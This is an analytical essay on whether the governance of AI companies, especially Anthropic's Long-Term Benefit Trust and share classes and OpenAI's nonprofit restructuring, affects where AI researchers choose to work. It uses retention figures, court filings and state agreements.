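In the best-known comparison, the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) found that 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, against 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and nearly 11 times more likely in the case of DeepMind. SignalFire took its retention figures from public LinkedIn profiles, which people fill in themselves and don't always keep up to date. The figure for Meta covers the whole company, because its AI division has no separate LinkedIn page.

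DeepMind's retention rate was two percentage points below Anthropic's, even though Google owns DeepMind and no independent trustees choose its directors. If governance were the main reason people stayed, the gap should have been much larger. Noncompetes may have kept some people at DeepMind. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic's rivals were using strict ones, which stop staff from going straight to a competitor. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, the people in Anthropic's figure joined between 2021 and early 2023. Anthropic's trust may have helped keep them, but most joined before the company had told the public about it.

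Two-year retention of 80% is good but not extraordinary. SignalFire (2026) puts attrition among engineers at large technology companies at about 9% a year. At that rate, 83% would remain after two years. New hires usually leave faster than long-serving staff, so the comparison favors the large companies. Still, companies can evidently keep most of their engineers without independent trustees.

More recently, the British firm Zeki Data used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 such people for each one who left, while OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta three. DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures fell from about 12 to 1 in spring 2023 to roughly 2 to 1 in summer 2026.

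These ratios depend heavily on how fast a company is growing. Suppose two companies each start the year with 100 researchers and lose 10. If one hires 160 people and the other hires 30, their ratios are 16 to 1 and 3 to 1, although researchers were equally likely to leave either company.

A rough correction is possible because growth equals hires minus departures. Dividing a company's annual growth rate by one less than its ratio of hires to departures gives departures as a share of its starting staff. Zeki puts annual growth in research and engineering staff at 152% for Anthropic and 97% for OpenAI. That implies departures of about 7% a year at Anthropic (1.52 ÷ 21) and 21% at OpenAI (0.97 ÷ 4.7).

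| Company | Still there after two years | Hires per departure | Annual growth | Implied departures a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | 152% | 7% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (summer 2026) | 27% | Ratio changed too much to estimate |
| Meta | 64% (whole company) | 3 (2025) | Not given | Not known |

The correction is crude because the growth rates are averages since 2022, while the ratios for Anthropic and OpenAI cover only 2025. A company that more than doubles every year also has many new staff who are still waiting for their first shares to vest. But the gap is large enough that Anthropic probably retains researchers better than OpenAI.

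Recruiters and staff hardly mention governance when they explain Anthropic's appeal. SignalFire credits the company's lead to researchers' autonomy, flexible working, clear career paths and Claude's popularity with developers. In SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025), which gives Anthropic's acceptance rate for technical job offers as 88%, the Anthropic recruiter Nick Lewis talks about the company's mission, its interviews and its leaders' openness. He never mentions the trust or who can dismiss the chief executive. Lewis recruits mainly for sales and related jobs, so a colleague who hires researchers may make a different pitch, but one would expect him to mention the trust if it were a big attraction.

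Five current and former DeepMind employees gave Nolan several reasons why people were leaving. Rivals were offering a lot of cash, staff were frustrated with Google's position in the AI race, morale was falling, and OpenAI and Anthropic could offer shares that might rise sharply when the companies went public. DeepMind had also tightened its publication rules, with a six-month embargo on some papers. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Meta, where one man controls most of the shareholder votes, attracted nearly as many of them as Anthropic.

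Money may also explain some of what looks like loyalty. Fortune (2025) reported that Amodei refused to match Meta's offers that year, arguing that nobody should earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague because Mark Zuckerberg happened to pick them. He was proud of the staff who turned Meta down. But investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at $1.5 trillion when it listed, about 24 times as much. Someone who held $10 million of its shares in March 2025 could have ended up with more than $100 million by staying, even after substantial dilution from new shares. Staff who stayed couldn't have known that their shares would rise this much, but they could have hoped for it.

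Researchers also follow their colleagues to new employers. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-folding system AlphaFold, moved from DeepMind to Anthropic in June 2026, and two researchers who had worked on AlphaFold with him soon did the same. One hire can therefore lead to several more, whatever attracted the first person.

Senior staff leave Anthropic for its rivals too. In November 2026 Cat Wu, who led the product side of its coding agent, Claude Code, joined OpenAI. The Claude Code team had lost three senior people in two weeks, according to TMTPost's *Cat Wu入职OpenAI，Anthropic上市前突现核心离职潮*.

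There are about half a dozen leading companies and at least as many plausible explanations for their success in hiring, so no statistical method can isolate the effect of governance. A change within one company is more informative, because more of the other factors stay the same. OpenAI went through such a change in November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman but couldn't prevent his return. If recruits cared a great deal about limits on leaders, OpenAI should have found hiring harder afterwards. But it grew from about 770 employees to about 4,000 in 2025. Some safety researchers left, and others may have turned down offers without telling anyone, but not enough to prevent this growth. The success of ChatGPT probably hid part of the effect.

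### What rivals offered instead

Anthropic's rivals have mostly competed for researchers with money and better working conditions, such as Meta's pay packages and OpenAI's faster vesting.

OpenAI also offered safety researchers computing power. In July 2023 it promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over the next four years, and invited researchers to join its new Superalignment team. This was a good recruiting offer because alignment researchers need computing power and rarely get enough. But nobody outside OpenAI's leadership could enforce the promise, and Leike's complaint about computing power came only ten months later.

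Companies can also offer recruits senior safety jobs. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness to oversee its work on dangerous capabilities, at $555,000 a year plus shares. It hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic for the job. Someone in that position may influence a chief executive a great deal, but the chief executive can still ignore the advice or abolish the job, just as OpenAI disbanded two earlier safety teams.

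Dubach observes in *Two Anthropics* that OpenAI and DeepMind have safety frameworks that share some features with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which called for stronger safeguards as models became more dangerous. He warns that the companies may have arrived at similar rules separately because they faced similar pressure from regulators. He also argues that rivals have less reason to copy Anthropic as it becomes a serious competitor for revenue and contracts. No rival is known to have copied Anthropic's trust.

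The legal form of a public benefit corporation has spread further. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, started as one in 2023, Thinking Machines adopted the form, and OpenAI's business became one in 2025. Founders give up fairly little control by accepting it, because generally only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to the public, and employees get no power to overrule anyone. Recruiting is also a doubtful explanation for OpenAI's change, which it made after long negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

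### Companies whose founders kept control

Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes at Meta, so the other shareholders together can't outvote him. In 2025 he often approached researchers personally, according to OODA Loop. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) reports that in the year to August, two engineers joined Meta for each one who left. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* attributes Meta's appeal to its scale, speed and very high pay for AI staff. In separate figures that Ning cites, Meta lost slightly more research scientists than it hired, which suggests that it did better with engineers in general than with researchers.

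Meta may have had to pay so much partly because researchers didn't want to work under Zuckerberg, which would support the view that governance matters to recruits. But they might equally have wanted extra money to join a company whose models had fallen behind, and we can't tell from the size of the offers which reason applied. In either case, Meta could afford the offers, and Zuckerberg kept his voting power.

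Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, a month after he announced he was leaving OpenAI. The company promised to release no products until it had built a safe superintelligence, so that commercial pressure wouldn't distort its work. By 2025 investors valued it at $32 billion, although it had about 20 employees. Its promise appeals to safety-minded researchers, but no independent body is known to have the power to enforce it or to dismiss Sutskever, who had used a similar power himself when he voted to remove OpenAI's chief executive in 2023.

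Murati's control of Thinking Machines didn't keep prominent researchers away. The company raised about $2 billion in July 2025. In January 2026 several of its staff, including the co-founders Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI. Fortune (2026) described the departures as a sign that new companies struggle to compete with established ones. Nobody who left is known to have blamed Murati's voting power.

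Departures alone did not visibly weaken Musk's control of xAI. He started the company with 11 co-founders, and at least six had left by February 2026, including Igor Babuschkin, who left to start an investment firm that would support AI safety research. That same month SpaceX, which Musk also controls, bought xAI. Co-founders are about as hard to replace as anyone, so this suggests that losing scarce people doesn't automatically force a leader to share power. But the departing founders aren't known to have made a joint demand, so xAI is a poor test of what they could have won with one.

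After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders spent years trying to negotiate a legal structure that would give them more independence, on the grounds that a single corporation shouldn't control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021, and Demis Hassabis stayed on as chief executive for another five years. Any rival would have paid for the founders' skills, but Google owned the company, its computers and its research, and would have kept all of them if the founders had left.

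The failed bid didn't visibly damage DeepMind's recruiting. In 2022–23, just after Google refused, DeepMind still made 49% of the research and advanced engineering hires that Zeki recorded in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Its share fell to 18.6% in 2025–26, after DeepMind had shifted towards products, restricted publication and gained richer competitors. One former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". Changes to researchers' daily work seem to have mattered more to them than who controlled the company.

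### Why recruits find governance hard to judge

A binding limit on a chief executive's power ought to help recruits choose between leaders. A leader who intends to abuse power would give up much more by accepting the limit than one who never does, and so should be less willing to accept it. But this helps only recruits who can tell a binding limit from one that merely looks binding.

In its prospectus, Anthropic calls its structure "novel" and describes five classes of shares. The trust has power over the board, and a company owned by the founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. A candidate with a week to answer a job offer is unlikely to work out who controls the company.

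Companies can also change their governance without announcing it. xAI gave up its status as a public benefit corporation in 2024, but the press didn't report it until August 2025. Anyone who joined in the meantime because of that status didn't know xAI had already given it up.

Even recruits who read a company's governance documents carefully can't tell how a limit on its leaders' power will work in a crisis. In October 2023 OpenAI had one of the strongest limits in the industry on paper, a nonprofit board that could dismiss the chief executive and had no legal duty to investors. A recruit comparing companies then would have ranked it near the top. In November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was back in the job within days. Anthropic's trustees have never publicly tried to remove a chief executive, so nobody knows whether they would succeed.

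Recruits can see whether a company's leaders appear to care about safety much more easily than they can judge the limits on those leaders' power. They can read the company's research, listen to its chief executive and ask friends who work there. This tells them something about what the leaders want now, but little about who could stop those leaders if they changed their minds.

In the worked example from the section on bargaining power, stronger governance prevented six departures a year and was worth $120 million. Suppose only one researcher in five can tell a binding limit from a policy that the leaders can revoke. The revocable policy would then provide $96 million of that benefit. The binding limit would add only $24 million, which gives a chief executive who cares about recruiting little reason to give up control.

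A company can also lose its reputation for safety for reasons unrelated to its governance. Nolan reports that some prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic before it went public. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told her that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". On the day it went public, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters demanded a ban on using AI systems to build more powerful ones autonomously. They objected to what Anthropic was building, so a stronger trust would do little to win them over unless the trustees used their power to stop that work.

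## OpenAI's restructuring and its former employees' campaign

In April 2025, while OpenAI's leaders were trying to end nonprofit control of the company, twelve former employees told a federal court that this control had helped OpenAI recruit staff. Former employees had previously complained mostly about safety work or exit contracts, but these twelve asked for a specific limit on the leaders' power.

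### What the 2024 plan would have removed

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit whose stated purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for computing power and staff. The nonprofit's board kept control of the subsidiary, and investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the mission came before their returns. OpenAI also capped their profits, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

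The board could overrule the subsidiary's managers on any subject and dismiss the chief executive. In May 2023, Altman told Congress that this unusual structure kept OpenAI focused on its mission. The board used its power of dismissal only once, against Altman that November, and the staff's threat to leave led it to reinstate him.

A nonprofit's directors also answer to state officials. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, including OpenAI, whose beneficiaries are everyone on Earth. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in that state. Either attorney general could go to court if the directors neglected the mission.

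In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its for-profit business would become a public benefit corporation and "run and control" its own operations. The nonprofit would own shares in it and pay for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. Altman would still have answered to a board, but the board would no longer have had to put the mission first. The attorneys general would also have lost most of their power over the business, since their authority came from the nonprofit's control of it.

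OpenAI said it needed the change to compete for money and staff. In a court filing, it argued that every significant rival could offer conventional shares, which attracted investors and recruits. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, adds that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on changes to the structure.

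### The court brief and the open letter

Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder and early donor, had sued to stop the conversion. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig asked the court on 11 April 2025 to accept a brief from the twelve former employees. The employees, who had held technical and leadership roles, argued that ending the nonprofit's control would "fundamentally violate" its mission. The judge refused to accept the brief because it made factual claims and didn't help her with the legal questions before her.

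Officials who could investigate facts were more useful to the former employees. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), dated 17 April, asked Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, to stop the restructuring. Its published signatories include ten former OpenAI employees, among them Kokotajlo, Hilton and Adler. Geoffrey Hinton and the Nobel-winning economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz also signed.

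The signatories wanted more than the old arrangement back, pointing out that the existing safeguards had not stopped management from trying to remove them. They asked the attorneys general to make sure that most directors had no personal interest in the for-profit business and that the board had the staff, budget and information to resist management.

Hilton and Kokotajlo had also signed the right-to-warn letter of 2024, which expressed little confidence in special governance structures. That view is compatible with supporting nonprofit control of OpenAI, because nonprofit control also gave two state officials authority over the company.

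OpenAI promised that the nonprofit would become one of the best-funded in history. The signatories answered that no price could make up for losing control of a leading AI company. They compared the plan to a nuclear safety nonprofit selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works. The comparison is persuasive if the nonprofit would have used its control, but Sam Altman's return days after the board fired him in November 2023 gives some reason to doubt that it could have done so successfully.

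### Whether nonprofit control attracted recruits

According to The Star's *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* (2025), the twelve former employees wrote that executives had repeatedly told staff how important the nonprofit's oversight was. They added that the structure had helped with recruitment and that many employees joined because the nonprofit's mission inspired them.

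OpenAI seems to have agreed, at least when that helped its case. In its letter to Bonta, it defended what it had done in 2019 by quoting the brief's statement that the structure was "critical to OpenAI's ability to attract and retain talent". Two pages later, it complained that the same structure did not offer employees "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests".

Nonprofit control may have attracted some researchers, while the unfamiliar shares may have put others off. But a company can change its shares without changing who controls it. The open letter noted that OpenAI had never explained why simplifying the shares required ending nonprofit control, and the final deal simplified them while keeping the nonprofit in control.

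The brief is some of the best evidence that governance affects where AI researchers choose to work, because it comes from people who made that choice. Still, the evidence is limited. Twelve people described decisions they had made years earlier, and they did so during a legal dispute about the same subject. Being inspired by a nonprofit's mission is also different from choosing an employer because its board can dismiss the chief executive.

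Todor Markov, one of the former employees, claimed that OpenAI's charter, its published statement of principles, served to attract and retain idealistic staff (The Decoder, *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*). If he is right, the charter helped OpenAI recruit but did little to restrain its leaders. Staff who had joined because a nonprofit controlled the company also had no vote on whether to keep that control.

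### From the reversal to the final terms

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. It said it had decided this "after hearing from civic leaders" and talking to the two attorneys general (quoted in Lawfare). A week later, the open letter's organisers replied that the new plan might be a step in the right direction but lacked detail, and Not For Private Gain (2025) set out what was missing.

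Settling the details took almost six more months. On 28 October OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group, which is controlled by the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation received about 26% of the shares, worth roughly $130 billion, and Microsoft about 27%. California had signed an agreement with OpenAI the day before, and Delaware announced that it would not object.

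The foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) ties these powers to a special class of shares that only the foundation's board can decide to give up. The memorandum doesn't specify who can dismiss the chief executive, so that power presumably belongs to the company's board, as in an ordinary corporation. If those directors refused to dismiss the chief executive, the foundation would have to replace them first.

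Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) objects that this lets investors remove directors they think care too much about the mission. That would be hard for now, because the foundation holds 26% of the votes. If it were opposed, investors would need about 90% of the remaining shares (66.7 ÷ 74), which they couldn't reach without Microsoft. If new share issues cut the foundation's holding to 15%, they would need only 78% of the rest.

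The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to add safeguards to a model or halt its release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the launch. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's, though he may attend all the company's board meetings as an observer. On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

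It is less clear whether the committee could stop an executive from using an unreleased model inside the company. The memorandum gives it oversight of safety practices in "model development and deployment", which might let it demand logs or a second approver for internal use. But the memorandum explicitly lets the committee stop only releases. A board document from September 2024 describes the committee's authority more fully, but OpenAI had not published it when the deal closed. Neither state's published terms mention executives' own use of models.

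| Term | Who applies it | What the attorneys general can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The foundation appoints and can remove company directors | Foundation's board | Act if the board neglects the mission when using this power |
| Only the mission counts on safety and security | Company's directors and the safety committee | Enforce the commitment |
| The safety committee can halt a release | Safety committee | Act if it neglects its duty; receive notice of major changes to its authority |
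| Most company directors are independent | Company's board, which judges independence | Enforce the requirement and question the board's judgement |
| The foundation gives 21 days' notice of a change of control, mission or its own special rights | Foundation | Review the change, at the foundation's expense |
| A second foundation director stays off the company's board | Foundation | Enforce the one-year deadline |

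These limits are binding because Altman can't cancel them. California can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing. Delaware can use its existing powers over nonprofits. Neither state's published terms give current or former employees a right to enforce them.

However, the attorneys general may choose not to use their powers. They are elected politicians with many other duties, and their successors may be less interested in AI. For some of the most important changes, the memorandum entitles them to advance notice but does not require their consent, so they would have to persuade a court to stop a change they disliked.

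### What critics say the deal gave away

*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* calls the deal a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan but a significant downgrade from the old structure, under which the nonprofit managed the whole business and had to put the mission first in every decision. The nonprofit now has a veto only over safety and security. On everything else, the company's directors balance the mission against other interests, and the nonprofit's main recourse is to replace them.

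Suppose, for example, that OpenAI's executives wanted to spend $100 million lobbying against a law that required independent control of AI companies' usage logs. The old board could have forbidden the spending as contrary to the mission, whereas the new company's directors could approve it as good for shareholders unless someone established that it was a safety issue.

The deal dropped two other protections, OpenAI's promise that the nonprofit would govern AGI once it existed and the exclusion of AGI from the technology that Microsoft could use under its contract. The deal also removed the caps on profit, and the foundation instead gets extra shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The October 2025 stakes valued the company at about $500 billion, so it would have to reach about $5 trillion, ignoring new shares. The critics worry that the prospect of these extra shares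 could make the foundation favour speed when it should be cautious.

They are also concerned about the overlap between the two boards. When the deal closed, every foundation director except Kolter was also a director of the company. The foundation's power to replace the company's board is of little use if the directors would have to dismiss themselves. California and Delaware required a second foundation-only director by 28 October 2026. Under California's wording, OpenAI can comply by removing an existing director from the company's board instead of recruiting someone new to the foundation's.

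Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The board's dismissal of Altman is a counterexample, but it was reversed, so it is little evidence that the nonprofit had effective control.

OpenAI replies that the nonprofit never gave up control. In a letter to Bonta, written before the final terms, it says the nonprofit can remove the company's directors "at any time, for any reason", and must approve a sale of the company or a change to its mission. OpenAI also argues that a nonprofit with no money for computing power could not influence AGI, and that businesses without a charitable mission would build it instead.

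The argument about money is serious, but it justifies conventional shares better than it justifies narrowing the nonprofit's authority. OpenAI has a stronger argument about oversight, which its critics partly concede. The attorneys general could always have supervised the old nonprofit, but nothing obliged them to do so regularly. Now senior company managers must be available to meet California's officials every quarter, and members of the foundation's board must be available twice a year. Officials may restrain leaders more by using a narrower power than by having a broader one they don't use.

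### The Musk verdict and a possible share listing

Musk kept trying to undo the restructuring and remove Altman. After three weeks of testimony, a jury in Oakland rejected his claims on 18 May 2026 because he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding. Fortune (2026) reported that the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit purpose. Musk said he would appeal. The verdict left the attorneys general's terms in place but removed the most immediate threat that a court would restore the old structure.

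Three weeks later OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, put the company's value at $852 billion and quoted it as saying it had not decided when to list. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reported that OpenAI was leaning towards 2027 and that Altman was seeking a valuation of $1 trillion.

A stock market listing wouldn't by itself end the agreement with California or the foundation's right to appoint directors. It would probably reduce the foundation's percentage of the shares, which would make the two-thirds vote easier for investors to win. The company's directors would also have a daily share price to consider in every decision outside safety and security.

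### Who changed OpenAI's plan

The attorneys general of Delaware and California have the strongest claim to having changed OpenAI's plan. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says OpenAI kept the nonprofit in charge after "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Officials have an incentive to claim credit, but OpenAI also gave its talks with them as a reason. The attorneys general could have sued to block the deal, and Jennings's decision not to object was conditional on specific commitments. Her review began on 9 October 2024, six months before the former employees filed their brief.

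Musk probably helped keep OpenAI under nonprofit control, though not in the way he intended. In February 2025 he offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, a bid that OpenAI dismissed as a sham. That same month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover. If the nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, it protects Altman from Musk and Microsoft as long as the nonprofit's board supports him. OpenAI's leaders therefore had a selfish reason to keep some form of nonprofit control before the open letter was written.

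More than 50 California labour and nonprofit organisations also pressed Bonta, according to KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*. OpenAI took such groups seriously enough to send him a 13-page rebuttal of a petition from some of them, and they are most likely the "civic leaders" mentioned in its May announcement. Investors mostly pushed the other way, and their demands help explain why OpenAI removed the profit caps. But they still accepted a nonprofit that appoints the directors, so they may have cared more about their returns than about who controlled the board.

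The former employees' letter appeared 18 days before OpenAI reversed course. Some of the final terms match the letter's requests, including a mostly independent board and the company's adoption of the charter. But Jennings says she focused on nonprofit control and the priority of the mission from the start of her review, and anyone applying charity law to OpenAI would probably have begun with those issues. Neither her announcement nor OpenAI's letter credits former employees with the change. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* thanks them, among others, for improving the outcome, but a former employee co-wrote it.

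There is almost no evidence that researchers' departures forced OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in control. Of the ten former employees who signed the open letter, seven had left in 2024 and three between 2018 and 2023, so none of them could still withhold their work from the company. No large group of current staff is known to have threatened to resign over the plan, as staff did over Altman's dismissal. OpenAI also cited competition for researchers as a reason to restructure. If its account is right, that competition worked against limiting leaders' power in this case.

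More plausibly, the former employees helped officials who had legal power. Unlike a labour group, they could describe first-hand what executives had told staff about the nonprofit. OpenAI had released most former staff from their non-disparagement agreements a year earlier, so they could speak with less fear of losing their shares. But the attorneys general could get documents from OpenAI, and Jennings had hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis. The former employees probably strengthened a case the officials were already building. Records of whether investigators interviewed them, or used the brief the judge had rejected, would show how much they added.

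Researchers at other companies would find this route hard to copy. Bonta and Jennings had authority over OpenAI because a charity controlled it, and no charity controls Anthropic, Google or Meta.

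## Anthropic's trust, share classes and dropped pause commitment

If researchers' concerns can lead any AI company to limit its leaders' power, Anthropic is the most likely one. Its founders had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders, and many of its staff fear the technology they are building. A trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, although no charity controls the company. When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, it created a special class of voting shares for employees, but the listing also gave the founders control of most shareholder votes.

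### Who elects the directors

Anthropic has five classes of common stock. Two carry a claim on profits, and the other three exist only to give votes to particular groups. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before the listing, describes all five.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
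| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | "Certain limited matters" | No |

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance) explains that, under the trust's original design, the trustees would elect a gradually increasing number of directors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the final prospectus that since February 2026 they have had the right to elect four of the seven directors. Filling one of those four seats requires additional approval, so the trustees can't choose their majority entirely freely.

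The trustees appoint their own successors by majority vote, after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board. They serve one-year terms, renewable without limit. Since neither the founders nor the shareholders choose them, they are more independent of the chief executive than most directors are.

However, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). It can choose directors and give advice. An executive wouldn't need a trustee's permission to use an unreleased model without safeguards, and the trustees could respond only if somebody told them.

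The seven co-founders vote through the single Class F share, and any four of them can decide how to cast its 50.1% of the general vote (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Ben Mann, often called a co-founder, isn't one of the seven. If the founders can't agree, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). New stock can't dilute the share, and it disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained members for 90 days. If exactly three remained, two people could control a majority of the general vote.

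Including their ordinary shares, which are about 9% of the company, the founders hold roughly 57% of general votes. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stock, but together they would still hold more than 51% of the votes. Founders who give shares to a charity may also keep the votes. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities.

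The listing also gave the founders control of another board seat. Before the listing, common shareholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei to the board and investors with preferred shares elected Yasmin Razavi, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Now the general vote, which the founders control, fills all three seats. The founders can't use it to choose or dismiss the trust's four directors.

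### Whether founders and employees can override the trust

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, the best-known early criticism of the trust, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had never shown that trustees could do anything stockholders disliked. Anthropic hadn't published the details that would have settled the matter.

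Anthropic's March 2025 charter, which an outsider later obtained from the state of Delaware, addressed part of the criticism. Overriding the trust required approval from either 85% of the voting stock or each of three groups: 75% of the founders' shares, half of the first series of preferred shares and 75% of the other voting preferred shares. Amazon and Google had no votes. These thresholds were high, but people who owned stock mainly for its returns could still have met them.

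Anthropic amended the charter in September 2026. In the new version, loops found no way for shareholders to override the trust without its consent, and inferred that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which isn't public.

If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, the prospectus introduced another way to do so. Its cover doesn't explain the "certain limited matters" on which Class E votes. Popular AI describes them as "specified protections". The simplest explanation consistent with these accounts is that the protections include the trust's powers, and that the founders need a separate employee vote to remove them. If so, employees now have roughly the role that outside investors had in 2025.

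None of these descriptions gives the majority that the employees would need. If 60% of voting employees supported the founders, the founders would win under a simple majority rule but lose under a two-thirds rule. The result would also depend on whether the rule counted all employees or only those who voted, and whether senior staff had extra votes.

### An attempt to remove the chief executive

A corporation's board normally appoints and dismisses the chief executive by majority vote. The trust's four directors could therefore dismiss Dario Amodei as Anthropic's chief executive even if the other three directors voted against it and the other founders objected.

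Under the 2025 charter, four votes might not have been enough to dismiss the chief executive. Certain decisions, listed in an unpublished agreement with investors, could require approval from either the investors' own director or 61% of the board, or five of seven directors. Nobody outside knew whether dismissing the chief executive was one of those decisions. By October 2026, loops found, the charter no longer contained this clause. The trust therefore seems to have become stronger on this point, although the founders have gained votes elsewhere.

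The trust would also need to have filled all its board seats. In October one was empty, so the board could have split three against three. The chief executive has a tie-breaking vote. The 2025 charter withheld it when he had a conflict of interest, as he would over his own dismissal, but a tie would still have left him in office. The trustees would first have had to appoint a fourth director, and perhaps get the additional approval that one seat requires, which might have alerted the founders.

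If one of the four directors became too afraid to oppose the founders, the trustees could replace that director. The founders would therefore need to win over the trustees, who have no shares to lose.

If the vote succeeds, Amodei is no longer chief executive but remains a director, because the founders control that seat. The founders' 50.1% doesn't let them remove the four directors who voted against him. If Mowshowitz is right, the founders can turn to the employees, who would then decide who leads Anthropic.

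If Anthropic's staff supported Amodei as strongly as OpenAI's supported Altman in November 2023, the founders would win a dispute with the trust under almost any rule. Many employees hold valuable shares and would expect the price to fall if Amodei left. The trust's main safeguard is that its trustees have no financial interest in the company, but the employees and founders who could override the trust have a very large stake.

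Employees could also threaten to resign without waiting for a vote, as OpenAI's did. A formal vote might help Anthropic's trust, because directors could ask everyone to wait for the result. A secret ballot would let employees who agreed with the dismissal say so without refusing to sign a letter in front of their colleagues.

Some people in the AI safety community have suggested a simpler precaution, which is for Amodei to tell employees now that he wouldn't campaign against a board that tried to remove him, and that they shouldn't undermine the board either. He could break such a promise, but employees would at least have heard it before they had to take sides.

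### Whether the employee vote restrains the founders

The employee vote restrains the founders if they could otherwise override the trust by themselves. If nobody could otherwise override it, the vote gives the founders a way around the trust. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, it has this second effect whenever employees agree with the founders, which they usually will, because people tend to join a company because they like its leaders.

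Employees could still protect the trust by voting against changes to it, a valuable power if the founders lose their staff's confidence. But there is no sign that Class E shares also let them dismiss a chief executive, elect a director or demand logs of how executives use models. A researcher who wanted any of those would still have to persuade the board.

Resignations would weaken the vote as a restraint, because opponents who leave lose their votes. Coxon and Zarkesh, for example, presumably have no say in whether the trust keeps its powers.

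The founders also influence who gets to vote, because they run the company that hires the voters. A few years of recruiting people who admire the founders could produce a very different electorate, even if no one intended to influence the vote.

Nothing public shows that employees or recruits asked for Class E. The covers of the October filing and the November amendment describe it in almost the same words. The only difference is that in the amendment, Anthropic authorises the class just before the offering closes instead of on its completion. Staff may have asked privately, or the founders may have worried about how employees would react if only the founders got new votes. Either would count as some influence, but establishing it would require meeting minutes or testimony.

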